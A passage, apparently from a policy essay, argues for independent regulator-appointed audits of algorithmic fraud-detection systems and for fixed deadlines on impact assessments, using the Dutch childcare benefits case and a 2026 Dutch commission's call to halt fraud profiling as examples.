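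A better arrangement would have a regulator choose the auditor and charge the operator for the work. The auditor would draw the sample and publish the results even if the operator objected. Personal files would have to stay confidential, which justifies restricting who sees them but doesn't justify letting the operator pick the cases.

Requiring an assessment by law does not guarantee that it happens in time. European data protection law has required organisations to assess the privacy risks of high-risk processing since May 2018. The Dutch benefits office did not adopt its assessment of the childcare model until March 2021, after the data protection authority had ruled against the model and two months after the cabinet fell. A fixed deadline would help, especially if operators that missed it had to switch the system off. In May 2026 a Dutch commission went further and urged a halt to data-driven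 fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported.
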